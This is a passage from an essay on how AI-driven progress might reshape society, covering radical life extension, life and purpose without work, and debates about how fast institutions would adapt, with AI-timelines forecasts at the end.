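| Share under 20 | 25% | 13% | 16% | 5% |
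| Share born in the past ten years | 12.5% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 2.2% |

Longer lives would delay the population decline that low fertility causes, but not prevent it. Once people began dying at 150, the population in the last column would shrink by a third every 30 years, just as it would if they died at 80. But people who stayed fertile longer might have more children, perhaps by starting a second family at 70.

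These figures describe populations that have finished adjusting, and the adjustment would take a long time even under compressed progress. If a treatment arrived overnight in the country with steady births, nobody would die for 70 years. After ten years the median age would be only 45, and 22% of people would still be under 20. People waiting for an older person's job or house could notice the effects much sooner.

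### Pensions, inheritance and careers

In the country with steady births, suppose people work from 20 to 65 and then draw a pension worth half a wage. If they die at 80, there are three workers for each pensioner, and pensions cost 17% of wages. If they die at 150, there are almost two pensioners for each worker, and pensions cost 94% of wages. To keep three workers per pensioner, people would have to retire at about 117.

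Amodei expects longer, healthier lives to ease the strain on America's pension and health programmes, because there would be more working-age people for each retired person. This would require the pension age to rise with the lifespan. But people over 65 would make up 65% of adults, up from 25%, and could vote to keep their pensions. Faster economic growth would make it easier to satisfy both sides. If AI fully replaced workers, pensions would have to come from the income of AI and its owners, and the number of human workers would hardly matter.

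All this assumes that people stay healthy. If they were frail from 80 onwards, almost half the population would need care, and few of those people could work longer to pay for it.

If people lived to 150, they would inherit much later. Someone born when her mother was 30 now inherits at about 50, but would then inherit at about 120. If the mother's savings earned 3% a year above inflation, each $100,000 would grow to about $790,000 in the additional 70 years. Governments that tax estates only at death would also have to wait, so they might tax wealth or gifts instead. If only the rich could afford life-extending treatment, a country's median age would barely change, but its largest fortunes would stay with the same people for much longer.

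The New York Times observes that American schooling and careers took shape when people finished studying in their twenties, retired by 65 and often died about a decade later. Training only once, at the start, makes less sense if a working life lasts nearly a century. According to Nautilus' *This Is Life at 400*, the demographers James Vaupel and Elke Loichinger suggest making part-time work normal, so that people don't have to build a career and raise children at the same time. Someone who spread today's 45 years of full-time work over the years from 20 to 117 would work about 18 hours a week. But that work would have to support almost twice as many years of life, so living standards would fall unless productivity nearly doubled.

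### Marriage after the children leave

Liza Mundy's Slate essay *The Jetson Fallacy* (2013) makes much the same complaint about *The Jetsons* as the historian Michael Bess does. Mundy was responding to four scenarios by the writer Joel Garreau about John and Ann Grant, a couple in their eighties in 2030. In one scenario medicine does little for them, and in another it could give their children something like immortality, but the couple stays married in all four.

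In one of Mundy's alternatives, the Grants divorce when their daughters leave home because life is now "very, very, very long". John marries a woman 20 years younger and has more children, giving his daughters much younger half-siblings. Ann has trouble finding a partner because men her age are marrying younger women. In another version, that convention has changed, and at 120 Ann lives with a 70-year-old boyfriend but prudently doesn't marry him.

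People who expect to live longer have more to gain from leaving a disappointing marriage. Suppose leaving lowers someone's happiness by 100 units at once, then raises it by 3 units a year. At 60, she would lose 40 units overall if she had 20 years to live, but gain 170 if she had 90. Even if the yearly risk of divorce stayed at 1%, the chance that a couple who married at 30 never divorced would fall from 61% if they lived to 80 to 30% if they lived to 150. The actual drop might be smaller, because couples who have been together for decades divorce less often than newer ones.

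Marriage would still be useful, for example by giving people someone to help them through medical treatment. *The Jetson fallacy* (Hot Air, 2013) quotes Mundy's example of needing somebody to drive you home after your third artificial heart. Friends could help too, but the law could stop a group of older friends from living together. The University of Virginia School of Law describes local zoning rules that limit how many unrelated people may share a home.

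### Judges, rulers and prisoners

American Supreme Court justices serve for life. If all nine joined at 50 and left only at death, a seat would open about every three years if they died at 80, and about every eleven years if they died at 150. Some presidents would then serve two full terms without appointing anyone. Fixed terms would solve this, but would probably require a constitutional amendment.

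Longer lives would make dictators harder to replace. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and the country held free elections less than two years later. A healthy 70-year-old dictator with access to the new treatments could expect to live another 80 years. Rivals might still overthrow him, but they could no longer expect to outlive him.

If people lived to 150 instead of 80, a life sentence that began at 25 could last 125 years instead of 55. A 20-year sentence that began at the same age would take up 16% of the prisoner's remaining life instead of 36%. Legislators who wanted to keep punishments proportionate to lifespan would have to lengthen the 20-year sentence, while those who thought a year in prison was equally bad at any lifespan would leave it unchanged and shorten life sentences.

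### How often people change their minds

Public opinion changes partly through cohort replacement, as older generations die and younger ones replace them. Suppose 30% of today's population support a reform, 70% of people born from now on will support it, and nobody changes their mind. Support reaches 50% when those born from now on make up half the population, which takes 40 years if people die at 80 and 75 years if they die at 150. But if 1% of the remaining original opponents also change their minds each year, it takes about 21 years with the shorter lifespan and 26 with the longer one. The effect of longer lives therefore depends heavily on how often people change their minds.

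People seem to change their minds rarely. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used surveys in which Americans answered the same questions three times, about two years apart. When someone's second answer differs from the first, the third helps show whether the change lasted. If the person really changed their mind, the third answer should match the second. If the change was a mistake or a passing mood, the third is equally likely to match the first answer or the second.

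For example, 2,259 people answered three surveys on whether abortion should be legal after rape, and 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If none of these changes were lasting, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third survey by chance. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

Of the 183 measures in the study, about 40% showed no sign of lasting change. For most measures, lasting change affected less than 1% of people, and it never affected more than 5%. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) applied a different method to 536 sets of answers. Settled views best explained 71% of the sets, lasting changes of mind best explained 16%, and the rest were unclear.

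Gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions about them showed lasting change, probably because public debate made many people reconsider. Dawn Baunach found that American support for same-sex marriage rose between 1988 and 2010 more because people changed their minds than because younger generations replaced older ones. By contrast, Kiley and Vaisey attribute the growth in support for legal marijuana mainly to generational replacement.

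These surveys may understate how much people change. The 2020 method cannot detect a shift that moves everyone's answers equally. Small changes also add up over a long life. If 1% of people change their minds on a question every two years, 26% do so at least once in 60 years of adulthood, and 48% in 130 years.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. It compared the small fields where they had worked with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

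After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the star's field and other scientists published more. Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6% in an earlier version of their paper. Much of the new work came from people outside the field who drew on different research, and it was unusually likely to become highly cited.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, not because the stars controlled grants or journals. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered the field where the star's collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication.

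If scientists stayed active until 140, their fields would keep benefiting from their work and collaborations, but newcomers might stay away for decades longer. If AI did most research, it might not stay away, but research funders could still defer to famous scientists.

### Would healthier old people be more open-minded?

Old people today often have failing memories, little energy and few years left to benefit from a new idea. A healthy 100-year-old who expects to live another 50 years would have more reason to learn, and perhaps more ability. Amodei suggests that medicine might return the adult brain to a more changeable state, though he is discussing treatments for conditions such as psychopathy.

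But better health alone may not be enough. Kiley and Vaisey found that many views are settled by 18, and that on some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, lasting change disappears after 30, when most people are still healthy. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier research gives little support to the belief that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. The star scientists in their own study may have been open-minded and still have discouraged newcomers.

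New circumstances look more likely to change people's attitudes. On eight of Kiley and Vaisey's measures, people over 30 changed more than younger adults did. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have little reason to consider until their own parents grow old. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer surveys that attitudes also change after major life transitions. Someone who trains for a new occupation at 70 and remarries at 90 would go through more such transitions than most people do now. If she instead spent those years in one job, with the same friends, she might hold the opinions of her youth for more than a century.

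## What would people live for if their work were not needed?

A career lasting most of a century is possible only if somebody still wants the work done. Under full replacement, most people would lose their jobs and everything those jobs provide. Jobs most obviously provide an income, but they also give people a timetable, company outside the family, a status that others recognise, and the knowledge that somebody needs them.

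People can have some of these without the others. A retired judge keeps much of her status after her last case. A father at home with a baby is unpaid, but he knows the baby needs him. A watchman at an empty warehouse has a wage and a timetable but no company, and he may suspect nobody would notice if he stayed at home. Even if governments or the owners of AI paid everyone a comfortable income, which is far from certain, people would still have to find the rest elsewhere.

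### Marienthal

The best-known study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory closed in 1929. When researchers from Vienna arrived in late 1931, about three-quarters of the families were living on unemployment relief. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) explains that the researchers handed out clothes and ran sewing and gymnastics classes because they did not want to look like reporters. According to Migrant Knowledge (2020), they compiled records on 478 families and collected time sheets from 80 people.

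The villagers had more free time than ever but did less with it. Loans from the free library fell by half. The main socialist newspaper offered unemployed readers a special price, yet it lost 60% of its subscribers in three years, while a lighter paper that cost more than twice as much lost only 27%. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel also report in *Marienthal* that most clubs shrank even after cutting their fees to almost nothing. The clubs that kept their members tended to save them money, like the cycling club, which helped with insurance.

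The researchers watched from a window and counted how often people stopped as they walked along the main street. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, but only 5 of 32 women did. One man described the end of his morning with the words "in the meantime midday comes around". The women had lost their factory jobs too, but they still had households to run. Many wanted to go back to the factory anyway, and not only for the money.

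Marie Jahoda, who wrote most of the book, later turned these observations into a theory. She called income the manifest function of employment, because it is what people have in mind when they take a job. Employment also has five latent functions, which nobody planned. It structures time, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a collective purpose, gives them status and keeps them active. Jahoda thought everyone needs all five. Hobbies and voluntary work can supply them, but seldom well enough, partly because most people do little unless something outside them sets the goals.

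Marienthal alone cannot confirm this, because the villagers were also desperately poor. They lived on about one schilling a day each, and 70% of them ate meat at most once a week. Lazarsfeld reported that monthly income averaged 34 schillings among people who still made plans, 30 among the resigned and 23 among those who had given up. The law also discouraged paid work, because a man who took a casual job could lose his relief for a long time. In 1930–31 villagers denounced neighbours to the authorities 28 times, and 21 of those denunciations were unfounded.

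### Unemployed and retired people

Researchers have since measured Jahoda's five functions in many countries. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined 106 studies. The table shows how much lower unemployed and retired people scored than employed people on four of the functions, in standard deviations.

| | Unemployed people | Retired people |
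|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 |

Even dull jobs seem to supply much of what Jahoda described. In a representative sample of 998 Germans, *The need for work* found that unskilled manual workers had more access than people without jobs to the latent functions, except for status.

Retired people are at least as short of company, activity and purpose as unemployed people, but they keep nearly all of their status. Retirement is less harmful than unemployment, which suggests that people don't need all five functions equally. *Is retirement good for your health?* (2013), a review by Iris van der Heide and colleagues of studies that followed people into retirement, found strong evidence that their mental health improved. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term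 unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. They had no job before or after, but once retired they were no longer expected to have one.

Status therefore explains a good deal of the misery of unemployment, and money explains some of it too. In Paul and colleagues' analysis, money was the strongest of the six predictors of mental health, followed by collective purpose and time structure. All six together explained only 19% of the variation, and some of that may be because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs.

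*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, 2022) separates the effects of work and pay more cleanly. It reports an experiment in Bangladesh that randomly gave some of 745 Rohingya refugees a simple job and others the same money without the job. The job improved their well-being, but the money alone did not. About two-thirds of those with the job were willing to keep doing it for a while without pay. The camps offered little else to do, so the same job might have mattered less to people with schools, clubs and a town to walk around. The experiment also doesn't show whether the refugees valued the job for its routine or because it made them feel useful.

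### People with money they did not have to earn

Lottery winners can afford to work less. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, compared Swedes who had won prizes of different sizes. A prize of about $140,000 reduced a winner's annual earnings by about 5.5%, mostly through shorter hours, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Winners were no more likely than others to change occupation.

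Winning the lottery made people slightly more satisfied with their lives. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, analysed 3,362 survey responses from players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but had no clear effect on happiness or mental health. A prize of $140,000 equalled about six years of a typical Swede's disposable income, so few winners could have stopped working for good. The results show that most people with some extra money keep their jobs, but they don't show how people would feel without work.

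The OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois was more directly connected to AI. Sam Altman has often said that AI may make some form of basic income necessary, and OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*. A thousand people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40, received $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

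*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one to two hours less a week and that the share with a job or looking for one fell by 4.1 percentage points. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and did not spend noticeably more time on their children, on improving themselves or with other people. They became more interested in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did. Recipients reported greater well-being than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third. Similarly, *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that stress fell sharply at first and then returned to its previous level.

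These results give little reason to expect that a basic income would lead to much more art and volunteering. But recipients gained only an hour or two a week, which is not much time to find a new purpose. They also knew that the payments would end, so giving up a career would have been reckless.

### Why none of these groups is a good match

All these people lived in societies that still depended on human work. Unemployed people are ashamed partly because their neighbours have jobs. The economist Andrew Clark (2003) found in British surveys that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were unemployed too. If that pattern held all the way to full replacement, nobody would have a reason to be ashamed of not working. Yet in Marienthal almost everyone was out of work, and many still gave up. The villagers were also hungry, though, and they knew that people in Vienna still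 had jobs.

Retired people can feel that they have done their share, but a 25-year-old who had never worked could not. Retired people are also old, and nobody expects them to start something new. Lottery winners and the people in the OpenResearch trial could return to full-time work whenever an employer would hire them, so their free time was a choice. If AI replaced all workers, people might escape the shame of unemployment, but they would have no job to return to.

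The evidence on unemployment is much more relevant to slow diffusion, in which some people lose their work while their neighbours keep theirs. Compressed progress could be harder still on people in the middle of their careers. A 45-year-old translator who spent twenty years acquiring her skill might see it become worthless within two years, before people had found other reasons to respect her.

### When even effort is unnecessary

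In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that AI is safe and that everyone shares in the wealth it creates, then asks what people would do all day. He separates two conditions that most discussions of automation treat as one. In the first, which he calls shallow redundancy, people no longer have to work for a living but still have practical reasons to make an effort. They have to exercise to stay fit, study to learn a language and spend time with their children to bring them up well.

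In the second, deep redundancy, technology makes these efforts unnecessary too. A pill keeps people fit, a change to the brain teaches them Portuguese, and a robot is a more patient and skilful parent than they are. People can still go running, but they no longer need to do it for their health. Full replacement would bring shallow redundancy almost by definition. Deep redundancy also requires precise control over bodies and brains, which would take either compressed progress in biology or a very long time.

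The same control would let people abolish boredom by adjusting their brains. Bostrom therefore thinks that feeling fulfilled would be easy, and that the harder question is whether people would have anything to feel fulfilled about. He describes five sources of value that could survive, including pleasure, the quality of experience (such as a deeper appreciation of music), activity that people value for its own sake, and artificial purposes that people set themselves, such as winning a match.

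His last source is people's ties to one another and to their traditions, where it matters who does something. A robot could tend a grandfather's grave, but it could not honour him on his granddaughter's behalf. Of the five sources, this seems the most promising for anyone who wants to be needed, because it calls for a particular person. It is less clear how much of a life it could fill, since few people have enough graves to tend, birthdays to celebrate and promises to keep to occupy them every day.

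### Achievement and games

The philosopher John Danaher would welcome the end of work because he thinks many jobs are bad for the people who do them, though he accepts that it would have a downside. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, he and Sven Nyholm argue that how much someone has achieved depends on the value of the result, how much the person contributed to it and how much effort it took. A doctor who approves an AI system's correct diagnosis has helped produce a valuable result but has achieved very little.

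In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher suggests that games could replace some of the lost achievement. He relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The easiest way to get a golf ball into a hole is to carry it there, but golfers agree to use clubs because the rule makes success difficult. A machine that put the ball in for them would defeat the purpose. By this definition, someone who builds a house by hand when perfect houses are free is also playing a game.

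At the end of Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), the hero imagines the inhabitants of a utopia learning that everything they do is a game. He fears that most of them would no longer think their lives worth living.

Critics of the games solution share that fear, and hold that a difficulty people have chosen is no substitute for one that matters in itself. The philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that a meaningful life requires engagement with things whose worth doesn't depend on one's own enjoyment. A retired surgeon who performs well in a hospital simulation saves nobody. Making a game dangerous doesn't solve the problem. A climber who chooses to climb without a rope risks her life, but nobody else is better off if she reaches the top.

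One reply is that much of what people are proud of is already unnecessary. A student who works out a proof of Pythagoras's theorem has discovered nothing new, and an amateur choir performs works that anyone can hear sung better on a recording. Neither thinks the effort is a pretence, which is a good answer to the claim that unnecessary achievements are worthless. But most choir members also have jobs or families that need them, so the choir does not show that a whole life could consist of such activities.

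### Go and chess after the machines won

Machines can already beat the best professional players of board games. In November 2019, Lee Sedol retired from Go at 36, more than three years after losing four games out of five to AlphaGo. He told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In later interviews he said he had learned Go as a kind of art made by two people, and that he could no longer enjoy it. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

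Most of his rivals kept playing, and their moves became more novel. Chess has done even better. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and within about ten years no human could expect to beat the best programs. Yet Chess.com, the largest online chess site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many had joined because of the pandemic, the television series *The Queen's Gambit* and players who broadcast their games, and some members may rarely play. Still, unbeatable machines clearly did not make people lose interest. Far more people watch human champions than watch programs play each other, even though the programs play better.

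Chess players who want to beat a friend can still do so, but Lee wanted to find the best moves anyone could find, and he could no longer do that once a machine played better. Scientists, doctors and engineers may be more like Lee, because they care about the result as well as the contest. A researcher who wants to cure a disease has no reason to keep looking for a cure once AI has found one.

Chess is also an easy case, because playing it never met a practical need. Its survival suggests that people could still find skill, company and status in a world run by machines, but it is no evidence either way on whether they could manage without being useful.

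### Status, care and religion

In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2025, 52% of American workers were worried about the future use of AI at work and 36% were hopeful. About a third expected it to leave them with fewer job opportunities. In another Pew survey, published that September, half of American adults thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% thought it would make them better. When asked about creative thinking, 53% thought AI would make people worse at it and 16% thought it would make them better.

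Neither survey asked what people would do without work. Gallup came closer in 2013, when 68% of American workers said they would keep working even if they won $10 million. The Swedish winners' behaviour makes that easier to believe, but neither group was considering whether to keep a job that a machine could do better.

Some experts expect little difficulty. In *Work Quake*, an essay collection from Imagining the Digital Future, the Canadian researcher Stephen Downes predicts that people will take to their new lives "like fish to water". He expects them to care for one another, service machines or have new experiences for others to follow. But he assumes that some tasks will never be automated, so he is not describing the full replacement of human work. Another contributor, Michael Wollowski, suggests that people without jobs might turn to spiritual practice, other cultures and their friends.

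Competition for status would almost certainly survive, because AI cannot make everyone come first. If a hundred people all care about the same ranking, only one of them can be the best, but up to fifty can if they care about fifty different rankings. A society without work would therefore do better with many small competitions than with one large one. Competition can also waste everybody's time. A flower show has the same number of prizes however many hours the gardeners put in, although the extra work does give their neighbours better gardens to look at.

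Care could meet the need that competition can't. A dying man may want his daughter beside him even if a robot is the better nurse. Paul and colleagues found no significant difference between homemakers and employed people in access to the latent functions, which fits what the researchers in Marienthal saw among the women. But there were few studies of homemakers, and they don't rule out a fairly large gap. Many homemakers also have a job to return to or a partner who works. Care gives people a purpose only while others want it from them. If a father turns to AI for comfort, his daughter may have less to do for him than she hoped.

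Religion may be the most durable of the three. The economist Eli Berman reported in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice* (2000) that about 60% of ultra-Orthodox Jewish men of prime working age in Israel were studying religious texts full time instead of working, even though many of their families were poor. He explained this partly as a costly signal of commitment to the community, since the men were giving up a wage. If nobody had a wage to give up, full-time study would no longer show the same commitment, and communities might demand some other sacrifice.

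The men themselves would give a different reason, that God commands Jews to study. An AI system may know the texts far better than they do, but it cannot fulfil a commandment addressed to them. Believers would therefore keep that purpose even if AI replaced all human work. People who do not share the belief can't adopt it just because they have time to fill.

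## How fast could society change, and what would slow it?

People would have a better chance of finding new purposes if AI replaced human work over fifty years instead of five. Schools, courts and families would also cope better with a slower change. The pace depends partly on AI and partly on everything that has to change around it.

### Cultural lag

The idea of cultural lag, in which institutions adjust late to new technology, comes from *Social Change* (1922), by the American sociologist William Ogburn. His best-known example is accidents at work. An injured American worker traditionally had to prove in court that his employer was at fault, which made some sense in a small workshop. By the 1870s, factories and railways were injuring many people in accidents that nobody in particular had caused. Most states kept the old rule until about 1910, when they began to require employers to pay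 compensation regardless of fault, and Ogburn counted the decades in between as lag.

Critics object that this makes technology the only cause of change and treats society as only catching up. Employers saved money under the old rule, and in 1911 New York's highest court struck down the state's first compulsory workers' compensation law, so part of the delay came from a conflict over who should pay for injuries. Laws can also change before technology does. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by about 90%, though they did not yet know how, and by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters.

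Ogburn accepted part of this criticism. In a 1957 article he wrote that any part of a culture can change first, though he still thought technology usually did in the modern West. The idea is useful with that correction, as long as nobody assumes the institution is always at fault. A school that bans chatbots may be slow to adapt, or it may have decided that children should write their own essays.

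### Why electric factories took forty years

The economist Paul David described the best-known case of lag in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power to each machine. Owners had to arrange the machines by how much power each one needed, often on several floors, and the whole shaft turned even when only one machine was in use.

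Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines, which saved little. The big gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. Motors provided about half of factory power by 1920, and productivity grew much faster in the following decade. The economist Paul David attributed about half of that acceleration to electrification.

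Owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, electricity was expensive at first, and few engineers knew how to design the new buildings. A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every meeting, form and approval is much like an owner who replaced the engine but kept the shafts.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they explain that they expect large and unpredictable social effects even from a "normal" technology, but think these depend more on how people use AI than on how capable it is.

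They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change. Speeding up the first stage does little to speed up the last. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The original essay gives the example of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. After such a failure, hospitals have reason to test the next program slowly, even if it is good.

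Their best evidence is that far more people have access to AI than rely on it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. A majority of American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. According to Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

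### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from the supply of research instead of the demand for it. It estimates that a century of progress in ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold. The estimate accounts for two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work.

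In their conservative scenario, computing power for training AI stops growing once AI matches human researchers, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the required growth to 10,000-fold, still a thousandth of the growth they expect.

That margin looks enormous, but it depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If a drug trial takes three years and nothing can replace it, ten million more researchers won't finish it sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could simulate some experiments, reanalyse old data and choose much more informative trials. They add that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance enough to offset slower fields. But the effect on society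 also depends on which fields advance, because a century's worth of progress in mathematics would change family life much less than the same amount in medicine.

They don't expect human deliberation to speed up in the same way. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

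### Five centuries in five years

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, uses a thought experiment to illustrate life beside AI systems that think a hundred times as fast as people. He imagines an ordinary person who lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences the five centuries as five years, while everyone else experiences time normally.

In the first year, England goes through three state religions in a single season, yet in December people still read by candlelight and travel by horse. In the fourth year, which covers 1820 to 1920, railways appear in January and the telegraph in March. In May, Darwin suggests that people descend from other animals. The telephone arrives in July, electric light in August and aeroplanes in November, and several of the person's friends die in the First World War in December. At that rate, the Second World War would last 22 days of the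 fifth year, and a baby would reach adulthood in 66 days.

The story conveys how bewildering such a pace would be, but it is less useful as a forecast of society. In real England, about twenty generations lived through those centuries at normal speed. Some grew up with railways and factories, formed unions, and argued for decades about safety and the vote. The slow observer benefits from their work without taking part. If AI compressed five centuries of technology into five years, every human would be in the observer's position, and nobody would have spent those centuries working out how to live with the results. AI systems might propose new customs and laws, but people would still have to decide whether to accept them.

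### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A process that speeds up only in part soon takes most of its time in the part that doesn't. If a share *p* of the original time runs *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If 80% of a process runs 100 times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process runs about 4.8 times faster (1/(0.2 + 0.008)). Even if the 80% took no time, the process would run only five times faster.

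Suppose a law takes 1,000 days to pass. If research and drafting take 800 of those days and AI does both 100 times faster, the law takes 208 days. But legislatures usually spend much of their time on hearings, bargaining and waiting for a vote. If research and drafting take only 300 of the 1,000 days, the same speedup still leaves a process of 703 days, about 1.4 times faster than before.

Raising a child speeds up even less. A thousand hours of lessons a year for 13 years is about 8% of the hours in an 18-year childhood. If AI taught the same lessons 100 times faster, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.09, equivalent to reaching adulthood at sixteen and a half. Even that is an overestimate, because the formula assumes the steps happen one after another. Children grow while they learn, so faster lessons would give them more free time but wouldn't make them grow up sooner.

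### Going round the slow step

People sometimes find a way around a slow step. Kenya had few bank branches in 2007, when a phone company began letting customers send money by text message. Tavneet Suri and William Jack reported in 2016 that at least one person in 96% of households outside Nairobi used the service. Kenyans got many of the benefits of a bank account without waiting for banks to build branches.

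In the example with a speed-up of 4.8, avoiding half of the slow part would raise the speed-up to 9.3, and avoiding all of it would raise it to 125. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the argument that very capable AI could do this by learning on the job, adapting to each organisation and removing the obstacles to its own use. New companies could also use AI from the start, much as new factories could be built without an overhead shaft, and take customers from older companies. An employer who needs an engineer could use AI instead of waiting for a child to grow up and train as one.

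In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham assumes that AI and robots can do every task a person can. Suppose the economy's potential output then doubles every year, but actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap between the two each year. At that rate, closing half of a fixed gap would take twenty years. After five years, potential output is 32 times its original level. Actual output has nearly tripled and is growing by more than 50% a year. Slow adoption would therefore delay rapid growth by only a few years.

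This result depends on organisations absorbing more change each year as the gap widens. If they could absorb only a fixed amount each year, output would grow in a straight line. Cunningham's draft gives no evidence on which case is more likely, though he argues that such large gains would give people a strong incentive to get round regulations.

Bypassing a slow step can also defeat its purpose. A government could replace a two-year debate with an emergency decree, but its opponents would lose their chance to object. Parents who want to raise a child also can't skip the years it takes her to grow up.

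Some effects of AI don't depend on organisations adopting it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI before using it to cause harm. Neither do people who want to use it to file a lawsuit, finish an essay or have a companion to talk to. This helps explain why courts and journals are already under strain.

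### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, at the level of top humans but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if developers built and deployed such systems within a decade, the result would not be normal at all.

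The main disagreement is about whether strong AGI is near. *AI 2027* expects AI to automate AI research and then improve very quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expected this self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. But they acknowledge in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

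### The evidence from 2026

The strongest recent evidence for fast change comes from inside an AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up had yet appeared. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate.

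The report quickly changed forecasts. In the joint statement a year earlier, all five writers had thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, unless developers deliberately slow down. METR's figures imply a speedup from AI that the group's most aggressive earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of occurring by November 2026. They were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but the new forecasts rely heavily on one report.

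They have also predicted AI's abilities better than its social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor call Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI's abilities in the following years "eerily accurate", but he conceded that his predictions about its social effects had mostly been in the wrong direction.

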